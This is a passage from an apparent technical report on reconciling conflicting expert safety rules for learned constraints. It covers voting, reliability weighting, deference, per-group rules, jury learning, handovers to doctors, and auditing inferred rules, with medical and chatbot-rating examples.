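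The number of test questions also matters. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Clemen suggested that the method probably needs more than ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the method to a panel of language models. With five test questions per subject, the panel answered 85.85% of exam questions correctly, compared with 86.52% under a simpler weighting. With fifty, the panel reached 87.42% and overtook the simpler weighting, which barely improved.

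Applying these results to prohibitions is an extrapolation, because Cooke's experts estimate quantities and don't forbid actions. The method suits rules with a numerical limit, such as a maximum dose or a minimum distance. For yes-or-no prohibitions, the detection rates described above serve the same purpose.

### Discussion until the experts agree

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues describe three ways to settle disagreements between doctors who read medical images: a majority vote, a decision by a senior arbiter, and discussion until everyone agrees. To compare voting with discussion, they had three retina specialists separately grade eye photographs for diabetic damage, then discuss every image they had graded differently.

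The table shows how many cases of moderate or worse disease each doctor or group found before the discussion. It uses the specialists' final consensus as the correct diagnosis. The ophthalmologists were eye doctors outside the specialist panel.

| | Disease found | Healthy or mild eyes graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist | 74% to 82% | 99% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88% | 99% |
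| Each ophthalmologist | 75% to 76% | 98% to 99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |

Three ophthalmologists voting together found more disease than any single specialist, even though the specialists had set the standard. This is a strong argument against always following one senior person's rule. But a majority vote among the specialists still missed 12% of the cases they later agreed on. Discussion raised the severity grade of 97 images and lowered that of 16, so often someone had probably noticed a small sign of disease that the others had missed. In a vote on prohibitions, that person's objection would have lost.

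The discussions also showed that the specialists were applying different rules. Some had been referring patients with certain deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, while the protocol set the limit at one. They also found that the official definitions did not clearly separate the grades, and agreeing on more precise boundaries resolved many disagreements. An arbiter who only gave a verdict on each image might not have resolved these differences.

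The same three people produced the consensus, so it is not independent proof of disease, and a persuasive colleague can lead a group to the wrong answer. Burgman and colleagues designed their procedure partly to keep dominant people from taking over. Everyone answers in private, a facilitator leads a discussion of their differences, and everyone answers in private again. A designer could do the same with disputed prohibitions and keep both sets of answers. If the juniors all move to the senior's view and nobody can give a reason, the agreement adds little evidence.

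Discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, but they need not discuss every case. Krause and colleagues used discussed grades to choose their software's settings, and these grades covered only 0.22% of the images used to develop it. The final program performed about as well as individual specialists. That result cannot be attributed to the discussed grades alone, because they had also enlarged the training set, sharpened the images and changed the network.

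### The case for deference

Senior experts have had more time to encounter rare dangers. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 5,000, and a doctor treats 500 such patients a year. After two years, the doctor has an 18% chance of having seen the reaction, and after thirty years a 95% chance. The evidence against relying on seniority comes from factual quizzes and average death rates, which hardly test this kind of knowledge.

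This argument supports the senior's prohibitions more than the senior's permissions. When only the senior forbids an action, the designer can keep the prohibition for the time being and ask what prompted it. If the answer is an accident that the juniors never saw, the vote count is irrelevant. If the senior gives no reason beyond habit, the only reason to keep the prohibition is the senior's tested reliability. Incident reports from many doctors can also replace one doctor's long experience. If ten doctors have each practiced for two years, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them has seen the reaction.

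Responsibility is another reason to defer. A senior doctor who answers for a patient's treatment has good grounds to object if a machine allows something the doctor has forbidden. That responsibility doesn't make the doctor's rule more accurate, but it supports letting the doctor add prohibitions to the reconciled rule for their own patients. Removing prohibitions should require more evidence, because the patient bears the harm if the doctor is wrong. Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, note that clinical supervision has improved patient safety. This supports having an experienced colleague check decisions, but not giving that colleague the final word on every rule.

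When the machine refers a case to an emergency team that must decide at once, the team has no time for discussion or testing, and a known order of authority keeps its members from also arguing about who decides. A designer reconciling rules in advance usually has time to discuss and test them. The senior expert's urgent decision can therefore apply to the patient at hand, while the panel reviews the case before the machine treats the decision as a rule.

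## Keeping rules separate when experts hold different principles

Voting, weighting the experts and deferring to a senior expert all produce a single rule. That is the right aim when experts disagree about facts, such as how often a dose harms patients, but it may be wrong when they agree about the facts and disagree about which risks are acceptable.

Suppose Drs B and C both estimate that dose 5 seriously harms 2% of patients with an arrhythmia. Dr B considers such harm 20 times as bad as withholding a safe dose, and Dr C considers it 100 times as bad. The threshold for forbidding an action is then a risk of 4.8% for Dr B and 1% for Dr C, so Dr B allows dose 5 and Dr C forbids it. More patient records would end the dispute only if they moved the estimate below 1% or above 4.8%. A compromise ratio of 60 would set the threshold at 1.6%, which neither doctor would choose.

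To find out whether experts disagree about facts or principles, a designer can ask each expert to estimate the harm separately from deciding what to allow. If the estimates differ, better evidence may narrow the dispute. If the estimates match but the decisions differ, the experts disagree about principles.

Some activities need one rule even when experts hold different principles. Drivers on the same road endanger each other if they follow different rules about who gives way, but two clinics can usually treat their own patients under different rules.

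### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied a disagreement that seems to be about principle. Three certified psychiatrists judged how four language models responded to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. After spending 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising, each psychiatrist rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them.

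They rated each response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors: severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical advice and "boundaries", which means how clearly the response states a chatbot's limits and recommends professional help.

Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

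The numerator is the variance from real differences between responses. The denominator adds the variance from some raters giving higher marks overall, and the remaining variance. For a single rater, the ratio ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor on the scale they used. For all factors together, it was 0.27.

Averaging the three psychiatrists' marks raised the overall reliability to 0.53. If further psychiatrists disagreed to the same extent, averaging the marks of nine would raise it to 0.75, which counts as excellent, although marks for boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists to reach that level. Adding raters would therefore make the average repeatable, but the average could still be a standard that none of them accepts.

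The three psychiatrists disagreed considerably on every topic, and their disagreement on suicide and self-harm was among the highest. A psychiatrist's rating differed from the group's average by about 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small for a five-point scale. Hallucinations ranked just above suicide, although Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed topics.

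### Three outlooks and an average that fits none

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different outlook.

| | Safety first | Engagement | Cultural context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could this response hurt someone? | Will this person go on to seek help? | Does it suit this person's culture and circumstances? |
| Average mark, all factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
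| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of harm (5 means none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |

The safety-first psychiatrist generally passed any response that avoided harm, even if it offered little help. The engagement psychiatrist failed even a harmless response if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. The cultural-context psychiatrist pointed out that a chatbot knows almost nothing about a user's situation, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly stated it came from an AI and not a professional.

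Few responses did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2 for boundaries. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and gave 170 responses a 4. The cultural-context psychiatrist gave 163 of those 170 a 2.

On the written scale, a 2 means that the response has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 means that it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. The two psychiatrists' marks average to 3, which describes a response with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, but neither psychiatrist judged the response that way.

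The wording of the scale may have caused part of this split. A response that recommends professional care but has no reminder that it comes from an AI matches half of the description for a score of 2 and half of the description for a 4. Clearer wording might have made the scores agree, but whoever wrote it would first have had to decide whether the reminder is necessary, and the psychiatrists disagreed about that.

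The evidence that conflicting principles lie behind the raters' different boundary scores comes from the interviews, not the statistics. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.20 for boundaries, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. But if one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any response above another. The scores mainly show that some raters were stricter than others.

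The marks for harm are also hard to interpret. On the written scale, a 5 means that a response has no foreseeable harm, so the cultural-context psychiatrist, who gave the highest marks for severity, apparently saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues instead take these marks to mean that this psychiatrist saw the most danger, and use that reading to argue that the psychiatrist's outlook was consistent.

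Three raters are too few to show whether the differences reflect schools of thought or individual views. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every response only once, so there were no hidden repeats to measure their consistency. They may also have come up with principles to explain their ratings only when an interviewer asked.

The psychiatrists rated texts and did not treat patients, so applying the result to constraint inference requires assuming that their ratings reflect how they would act. A psychiatrist who marks a response down might say much the same thing in a clinic. Each text was also a single reply with no history, and one psychiatrist noted that raters had to imagine the user and might imagine different people. The part of the disagreement that comes from this missing context might shrink if the raters knew more about the user.

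Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would settle the remaining disagreements, because an expert would have to give up a clinical philosophy. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response," whereas the retina specialists who resolved their differences by discussion were looking for signs of a disease.

### Agreement on a checklist

Experts can agree much better about similar material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who might be suicidal. Three of them rated each conversation on a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The three raters were still not unanimous on 25% of the judgements, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

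The form had already settled one question that divided the psychiatrists, because its rules deny the top rating for boundaries to a chatbot that never reminds the user that it is an AI. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the checklist. The result shows that experts can apply a rule consistently once someone has chosen it, but not that they would have chosen the same rule.

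### Where the dividing lines run

To keep rules separate, the designer has to decide whose judgements to group together. Studies of how the public judges AI safety suggest that grouping people by obvious categories, such as expertise, age or ethnicity, is not enough. These studies concern ratings of texts and images, so they are only indirect evidence about prohibitions inferred from demonstrations.

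*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two collections of safety ratings. For the smaller one, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the other raters on 34% of them. The experts alone considered 30% of the 350 conversations unsafe, and the majority alone considered 4% unsafe.

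A split this one-sided suggests that the experts were mostly stricter or noticed more. If so, separate rules for experts and the public would be a strict rule and a lax one, and would do a poor job of respecting two different principles. Aroyo and colleagues also say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences in belief from mistakes and poor task design.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. Some groups noticed harms that others missed. In simulations with five-person panels, the Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that panels of everyone else would have passed.

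Even so, people in the same group disagreed with each other almost as much as with outsiders. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Most groups scored between 0.9 and 1.2, and the highest score, for Black raters aged 18 to 27, was about 1.4. The study used images that had tended to divide earlier raters, so overall disagreement was probably higher than usual. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that DICES did not systematically select disputed cases in this way.

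According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that people's moral values and rating habits predict their safety judgements better than demographics do, but are costly to record. A designer working with a handful of safety experts can collect this information at low cost by asking them. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before they begin, and that designers keep the ratings labelled by outlook.

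### A rule for each group or site

To keep rules separate, the designer can group the experts by the principles they state, or sort the demonstrations automatically if the experts can't be asked. The program then infers one rule per group, and the head of each clinic or service chooses in advance which rule applies there. A crisis line, for example, could adopt the rule of experts whose principles suit people in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues point out that this does not work for a general-purpose chatbot, because its next user may or may not be in crisis.

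Keeping rules separate means inferring each one from fewer demonstrations, which makes false prohibitions more likely. Someone also has to test and update every rule. A patient who moves between clinics may get contradictory advice, and local rules can become outdated. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that safety judgements shift over time as well as between groups, and recommends regular checks on whose views dominate the data.

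The choice of rule also affects some people more than others. Jafari and colleagues note that strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may lead users to mistake a chatbot for a professional. The head of a service should consider whom each rule would harm, as well as which experts are most persuasive.

### Choosing a panel by jury learning

A program can predict how each expert would judge a new case and let the user choose whose predictions count, instead of fixing one rule for a whole site. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built such a system in *Jury Learning* to decide whether online comments are toxic. Their data contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280.

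The program learns to predict a person's rating from the text of the comment, the groups the person belongs to, and the person's earlier ratings. The user specifies a jury of twelve, for instance six women and six men. The program draws people from the data to fill the seats, predicts their ratings, and takes the average. It repeats this 100 times and reports the median result, so one unusual jury has little influence.

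On comments held out from training, the program's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given people's demographic groups but not their individual ratings was off by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement came from using individual ratings, which is another reason not to rely on demographic groups.

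Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse reversed the standard model's decision on about 14% of comments, which tended to be ones the original raters had disagreed about.

For safety rules, the jurors would be the experts. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a doctor choosing between treatments could use a jury that reflects the patient's views on quality of life. In the dose example, a patient who accepts more risk for more relief might give more jury seats to doctors who share Dr B's principle.

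Whoever selects the panel makes the decision. The system needs many judgements from each expert, and recording personal details about the experts puts their privacy at risk. Its predictions are least certain in rare situations, where nobody has recorded what the experts would do. A description of the experts is a poor substitute for their recorded judgements. When Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small language model to imitate a particular demographic group, its ratings correlated with that group's at only about 0.23.

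A mixed panel also brings back the problem of averaging. If the safety-first and cultural-context psychiatrists sat on the same panel, scores of 4 and 2 would still average to 3. Choosing a panel determines whose principles count, but combining its members' prohibitions still requires a quota or some other rule.

### Shopping for the laxest expert

If users can choose between rules, they may keep switching until one allows what they want. Free choice then has the same effect as the intersection rule, which missed 67% of dangers in the earlier example with five experts.

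The simplest solution is to take the choice of rule away from the person making the request. A hospital can assign a rule to each ward in advance and let users switch only to a stricter one.

The designer can also set a common floor of prohibitions that no group can remove. A floor of only unanimous prohibitions adds no protection, because switching to another group's rules never avoids those anyway. A floor of everything that at least two groups forbid works like a quota of 2, which missed only 0.7% of dangers in the same example. But it lets any two groups impose their shared prohibitions on all the others, which removes much of the freedom that separate rules were meant to preserve. A floor limited to actions with demonstrated harm interferes less with differences of principle, though it leaves out undocumented dangers.

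Records can also discourage shopping for a favorable jury. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the make-up of each jury, and their program can find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. An auditor could use this to look for juries that judged a dangerous action acceptable only because of who was chosen for one seat.

Shopping among experts for a preferred rule is sometimes legitimate. A patient who asks for a second opinion is also looking for a different answer, and we usually accept this because the patient bears the risk. This reason does not justify a driver choosing the laxest rule on overtaking, because other road users share the risk.

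### A strict rule while a person decides

When experts disagree and the harm could be serious, the machine can temporarily apply the union rule and hand the case to a person. Jafari and colleagues also recommend human review when experts strongly disagree.

A hospital trial shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. It tested a computer alert warning doctors against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* explains that doctors who received the strict version had to phone the pharmacy to continue, while the others saw an ordinary warning they could easily dismiss. Penn Medicine reports that doctors held back from reordering the drug for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of the strict alerts, compared with 13.5% of the ordinary ones.

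The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the strict group had waited for a drug they needed. None was harmed, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and noted these delays as an exception. A handover therefore needs a deadline and a named person who will answer.

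In the dose example, the union rule leaves no permitted dose for a patient with an arrhythmia. A handover could then work as follows.

1. The machine recommends no dose. In the meantime it follows a default that all three doctors approved beforehand, which has to cover patients who already take the drug as well as new ones.
2. It sends the doctor on call a short note. The note lists the doses that each of the three doctors forbids and gives their reasons where the machine has them. It also asks for facts that might end the conflict, such as whether a heart monitor is available and what other drugs the patient takes.
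3. The doctor has a fixed time to answer, perhaps 30 minutes, or less if the patient is getting worse. If no answer comes, the case goes to a second named doctor. The machine never treats silence as permission.
4. The doctor chooses a dose and records the reason. The choice applies only to this patient.
5. The three doctors review the recorded cases together and decide whether any of them justifies a change to the rule.

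The main drawback is the time this takes doctors. Thirty such patients a week at ten minutes each would take five hours. If the review confirms that all three doctors accept doses 4 to 6 when someone watches the heart rhythm, and 20 of the 30 patients can have a monitor, only ten handovers a week would remain.

A busy doctor may start approving cases without reading the note. The outcome can also depend on who is on call, because a patient without a monitor might get dose 5 under Dr B and dose 3 under Dr C. If the same conflict keeps coming back, the hospital needs a lasting decision.

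### A published decision

A hospital committee, a regulator or a company can choose between the principles, publish the choice and take responsibility for it. OpenAI does something like this with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for changing individual rules and presents the document as open to outside criticism. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the document, and changed parts of it where they disagreed.

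Developers who consult experts still have to choose which standard a model should follow. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. That figure measures how closely the model follows the company's chosen standard, which a psychiatrist with a different outlook might still reject.

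Consultation takes time, and publishing a choice invites criticism from people whose principle was rejected. The process can also fail if the committee's members share one outlook, or if nobody outside the committee can overturn its decision. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers may judge a response differently from psychiatrists, so a panel made up only of doctors already favours some principles over others. A survey has a similar weakness, because a majority may be content with a rule whose risks fall on a minority.

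In the three doctors' case, the hospital should state how much risk of a dangerous heart rhythm it accepts in exchange for relief, and for which patients. It should also record which doctor dissented and why, who may grant an exception, and when the committee will review the decision.

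## Testing the reconciled rule before use

Once the hospital has chosen a rule, it has to find out whether the rule is safe enough for a machine to follow. This is hard because nobody knows the true rule to compare it with, and letting the machine treat patients to count the harm could injure people.

Demonstrations that were not used to infer the rule can reveal a false prohibition if they show an expert doing something the rule forbids. They rarely reveal a prohibition that the rule is missing, so the tester also needs other evidence.

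### What to measure

A single score can hide which kind of error a rule makes. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the inferred and true forbidden regions overlap. If the true region has ten cells, a rule that forbids five of them and nothing else scores 5/10, or 0.5. A rule that forbids all ten and ten safe cells scores 10/20, also 0.5, even though the first rule misses half the dangerous cells and the second misses none. The tester should therefore count missed and false prohibitions separately, as Qiu and colleagues do in their maps of inferred obstacles.

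A low violation rate can also mislead. In one of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, a method that imitated the expert broke the constraint in only 0.1% of steps but reached the goal from 5 of 20 starting points. Even a planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its steps in forbidden areas because the vehicle cut corners. Running the machine with a known rule first is useful because it shows how many violations come from its control system.

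*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard benchmark for constraint inference. It reports how often a policy breaks the constraint and how much reward the policy earns before its first violation. On a simulated walking robot, two methods never broke the constraint and earned rewards of 28 and 49. A third broke it in 7% of runs and earned 93, and a fourth broke it in 19% and earned 127. The choice between them depends on both measures and on how bad a violation is.

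Tests that measure the time to a violation also need a carefully chosen starting point. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, measures from when the robot first engages with an object, because otherwise a robot that stood still for a while would look safer.

The tester should also report the share of situations in which the reconciled rule permits no action, as the union rule did for patients with an arrhythmia.

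### What the benchmarks leave out

Liu, Luo and colleagues used simulated experts because nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey. They chose a constraint, trained a program to obey it, and checked whether each method could recover it from the program's behaviour. Five tasks limit a robot's position. Two more are based on German motorway traffic: one limits a car's speed to 40 m/s, and the other requires a gap of at least 20 metres.

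The study tested demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained violations, and the learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share grew. But the violations came from adding random actions, whereas an expert with laxer standards breaks the same rule repeatedly. The study's test with "multiple constraints" had one simulated driver obey both the speed limit and the minimum gap, so it involved no disagreement between experts.

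Liu and colleagues' survey describes similar grid, robot and driving benchmarks. Qiao and colleagues' work on mixed demonstrations comes closest to a test with conflicting experts, but it checks the policy for each type of expert against that type's own constraint and does not score a single rule that combines the constraints.

More recent benchmarks don't fill this gap. *MPMMine* (2026) comes from the neighbouring field of learning the constraints of planning and optimisation problems from examples. Its 20 problems have thousands of valid and invalid solutions for each instance and a program that checks them, so a tester can count how often learned constraints accept an invalid solution or reject a valid one. However, each problem has one correct set of constraints, and the examples don't come from experts who disagree about what those constraints are.

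A designer can test the reconciliation method on simulated experts who conflict. One expert could follow a correct prohibition that the others lack, another could have a harmless habit, and a third could sometimes be careless. If the method discards the correct prohibition in simulation, it may well do the same with real experts.

### A procedure to follow

1. Set limits for each kind of error before looking at any results, and name the person who can reject the rule.
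2. Simulate experts with known, conflicting rules. Give each one about as many records as the real expert has, with similar gaps, and run the whole process on them.
3. Collect real cases whose answers are clear from incident reports or later outcomes. Keep them separate from cases already used to estimate the experts' reliability.
4. Count missed and false prohibitions, situations with no permitted action, and the reward earned before any violation. Measure the reward in a simulator if a real trial would be unsafe.
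5. Leave out one expert at a time, repeat the process, and list every prohibition and permission that changes.
6. Halve and double the thresholds. Then assign some demonstrations to the wrong expert, both at random and in a block, such as all of one doctor's night shifts.
7. Ask people to review every prohibition that rests on one expert, or on situations that no expert visited.
8. Accept, change or reject the rule. After a change, test it again on fresh cases.

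Changing the thresholds matters because a setting such as the one in Shah and colleagues' method can decide whether a prohibition appears. Putting the wrong names on demonstrations did little harm in Qiao and colleagues' test because their program sorted the demonstrations again in each round. A process that relies on the names in hospital records lacks this protection, so one of Dr B's records of dose 5 filed under Dr C's name can remove Dr C's prohibition.

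A useful test also varies how the situation is described and what goal is assumed. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a treatment for each. When they repeated the sorting from different random starts, the recommended treatments matched the original ones only 26% of the time. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that a policy learned from past records depends heavily on the reward function.

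If the machine will work in more than one place, the tester should try the rule in places that were not used to infer it. *ILCL* (2025) does this by moving learned constraints to new, randomly generated environments and training a policy in each.

### Leaving out one doctor

The table shows how each combined rule changes when one of the three doctors is left out. In the majority column, the rule still requires two objections after a doctor is removed.

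| Doctor left out | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | Allows 7 and 8 without an arrhythmia | Allows 7 and 8 with an arrhythmia | No change |
| Dr B | Allows 1 to 3 with an arrhythmia | No change | Forbids 7 and 8 with an arrhythmia |
| Dr C | Allows 4 to 6 with an arrhythmia | Allows 7 and 8 with an arrhythmia | No change |

Leaving out Dr B removes a permission from the intersection rule, so that permission rests on Dr B alone. A reviewer who checked only prohibitions would miss this, although relying on one person may be more dangerous for a permission than for a prohibition.

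With a fixed quota, the designer can predict from the vote counts how removing an expert will change the rule. A prohibition with exactly the required number of objections disappears when one objector is removed. If the method pools demonstrations or estimates reliability from agreement, the designer has to rerun it in full, because each expert's records affect how it treats the others.

A prohibition that survives this test is not necessarily correct, because leaving out one expert cannot expose an error that all of them share.

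### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital infers rules from five doctors and is deciding whether to require one, two or three objections to forbid a dose. It has 1,000 cases, 100 known to be dangerous and 900 known to be safe. It also checks 200 complete situations to see whether any leaves no permitted dose. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Limit | One objection | Two objections | Three objections |
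|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases allowed, of 100 | At most 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Safe cases forbidden, of 900 | At most 90 | 342 | 72 | 18 |
| Situations with no permitted dose, of 200 | At most 4 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward before any violation, compared with the doctors | At least 80% | 58% | 88% | 84% |
| Dangerous cases allowed, worst result with one doctor left out | At most 8 | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| Dangerous cases allowed, worst result with thresholds halved or doubled | At most 8 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
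| Dangerous cases allowed, 10% of demonstrations under the wrong name | At most 8 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The hospital chose a limit of 4 in the first row to be confident that the true miss rate was below 10%. With 4 misses in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to just under 10%.

Only the rule with two objections stays within every limit. It also does the least total harm on these cases if a missed danger is between 9 and 135 times as bad as a false prohibition. But the test set has a higher proportion of dangerous cases than the hospital would normally see. If only one in a hundred actions at the hospital is dangerous, a missed danger has to be at least 99 times as bad as a false prohibition for the rule with two objections to do less harm than the rule with three.

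Leaving out Dr E raises missed dangers from 3 to 7, and all four additional cases involve kidney disease. The doctors review the kidney disease prohibition and two others that have little support.

| Prohibition | Objectors, with suitable patients seen | What the doctors say | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses above 6 with kidney disease | Dr D (4), Dr E (60) | Dr E has seen two patients harmed | Keep, whatever the vote |
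| Doses below 3 over the age of 80 | Dr A (2), Dr C (0) | Both would give them | Remove |
| Dose 5 with low blood pressure | Dr B (45), Dr E (50) | Both avoid it, but neither knows why | Keep while someone checks outcomes |

The prohibition for kidney disease had two votes, but one came from Dr D, who had seen only four suitable patients. The prohibition therefore rested on the vote of Dr E, who has a good reason for it. The prohibition for patients over 80 came from two doctors who had hardly ever faced the choice.

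The hospital therefore provisionally adopts the rule with two objections, makes these changes, and refers situations with no permitted dose to a doctor. It cannot reuse the 1,000 cases to show that the changes worked, because it used them to decide what to change. If the rule also meets the limits on new cases, it can move to a trial in which it does not yet affect treatment.

### The Constraint Transformer

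An audit this clean is rarely possible with real records. Fang and colleagues used a method called the Constraint Transformer to infer constraints for sepsis treatment. They used the records of 14,313 patients for learning and 6,275 for validation. The records included 48 indicators of each patient's condition and the doses of fluids and vasopressors in each four-hour window.

A transformer is a neural network that can take a whole sequence into account. Here it uses the patient's history to give each step of treatment a cost $c_t$ and a weight $w_t$, and the cost of the whole treatment is

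$$C(\tau)=\sum_t w_t\,c_t$$

The same dose can therefore have a different cost for two patients whose current condition is the same.

The records have no labels for unsafe treatments, so Fang and colleagues generated treatments that they assumed would include violations. To do this, they trained another model to imitate the physicians and predict how patients would respond, then set it a very high target reward. The Constraint Transformer learned to give these treatments a high cost and the physicians' treatments a low one. Finally, they trained a policy to earn reward while keeping the total cost within a limit.

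The table compares the vasopressor doses, in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The unconstrained policy came from an earlier method called DDPG, and the hand-written rule penalised doses above 1 and large volumes of fluid.

| | Physicians | Unconstrained policy | Hand-written rule | Constraint Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Doses above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% | 0% | 0% |
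| Changes of more than 0.75 between windows | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest recommended dose | – | – | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Fang and colleagues call the hand-written rule overly conservative because it almost eliminates use of the drug, and they consider the Constraint Transformer's doses more appropriate. But the Constraint Transformer's highest dose is near the bottom of the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2. The zeros show that the policy avoids very high doses, but they don't measure how many patients would get too little of the drug.

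Another of their results is hard to reconcile with that maximum. The root-mean-square gap between the policy's vasopressor doses and the physicians' was 1.13, against 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. If no recommended dose exceeds 0.11, the gap can be at most 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43 for the same patients and units. The two results must therefore come from different policies, patients or units, and an auditor would need to know which before relying on either.

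The method also treats the doctors as one expert whose decisions are optimal, an assumption that Fang and colleagues describe as unrealistic. If two similar patients received different doses, their histories may have differed, or their doctors may have followed different rules. Leaving out one doctor's decisions at a time could help distinguish these explanations if the records name the doctors.

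### Three readings of the physicians' high doses

The 2.27% of physicians' doses above 0.75 could be errors, justified exceptions, or a sign that 0.75 is a poor threshold. Small overshoots are unlikely to explain them, because three quarters were also above 0.9. Some may be recording errors or brief emergency doses. The data keep only the highest dose in each window, so a short spike looks the same as four hours at that level. Large changes between windows were about as common as the high doses, which suggests that many were short-lived.

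Some exceptions may also be justified. A doctor may give a very high dose because the patient will otherwise die. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that the lethal dose varies between patients. The threshold comes from a correlation between high doses and mortality, which would exist even if the drug did no harm, because the sickest patients need the highest doses.

Doctors could decide between these explanations by reviewing a sample of the high doses without knowing which patients survived. If most are errors, the designer can remove them and keep the limit. If most are justified, the rule needs an exception that describes those patients. If the reviewers see no particular danger at 0.75, the limit should move. Lowering a machine's rate of high doses to 2.27% would not alone make it as safe as the physicians, since it might give those doses to the wrong patients.

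### Why matching survivors proves little

Fang and colleagues also tested whether their policy resembled the treatment of patients who survived. They took equal numbers of survivors and patients who died, ranked them by the gap between the policy's dose and the physician's, and calculated the share of survivors in the half with the smallest gaps, which would be 50% by chance.

For both drugs together, one unconstrained policy scored 51.2% and the policy with the inferred constraint scored 60.0%. An unconstrained policy of the same kind as the constrained one scored 58.9%, so the constraint accounts for only about one of the nine points gained.

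The score can reward undertreatment. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients receive a dose of 0.1 and 80 survive, while 100 severely ill patients receive 0.5 and 20 survive. A policy that gives nobody the drug is closer to the doses the mildly ill received, so it scores 80%, their survival rate. A policy that copies every doctor exactly matches all the patients equally well, so it scores about 50%, the overall survival rate.

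Some graphs show more deaths among patients whose doses differed further from a policy's advice. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns against reading them as proof that the policy is valid, and notes that Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve from a random policy and from one that never treats anyone. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), closer agreement with one of two learned policies was associated with lower mortality. That policy tended to recommend lower doses, and the sedative propofol accounted for much of this association.

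Researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, does so using age, sex, weight and a score for organ failure. This helps only with differences that the records capture.

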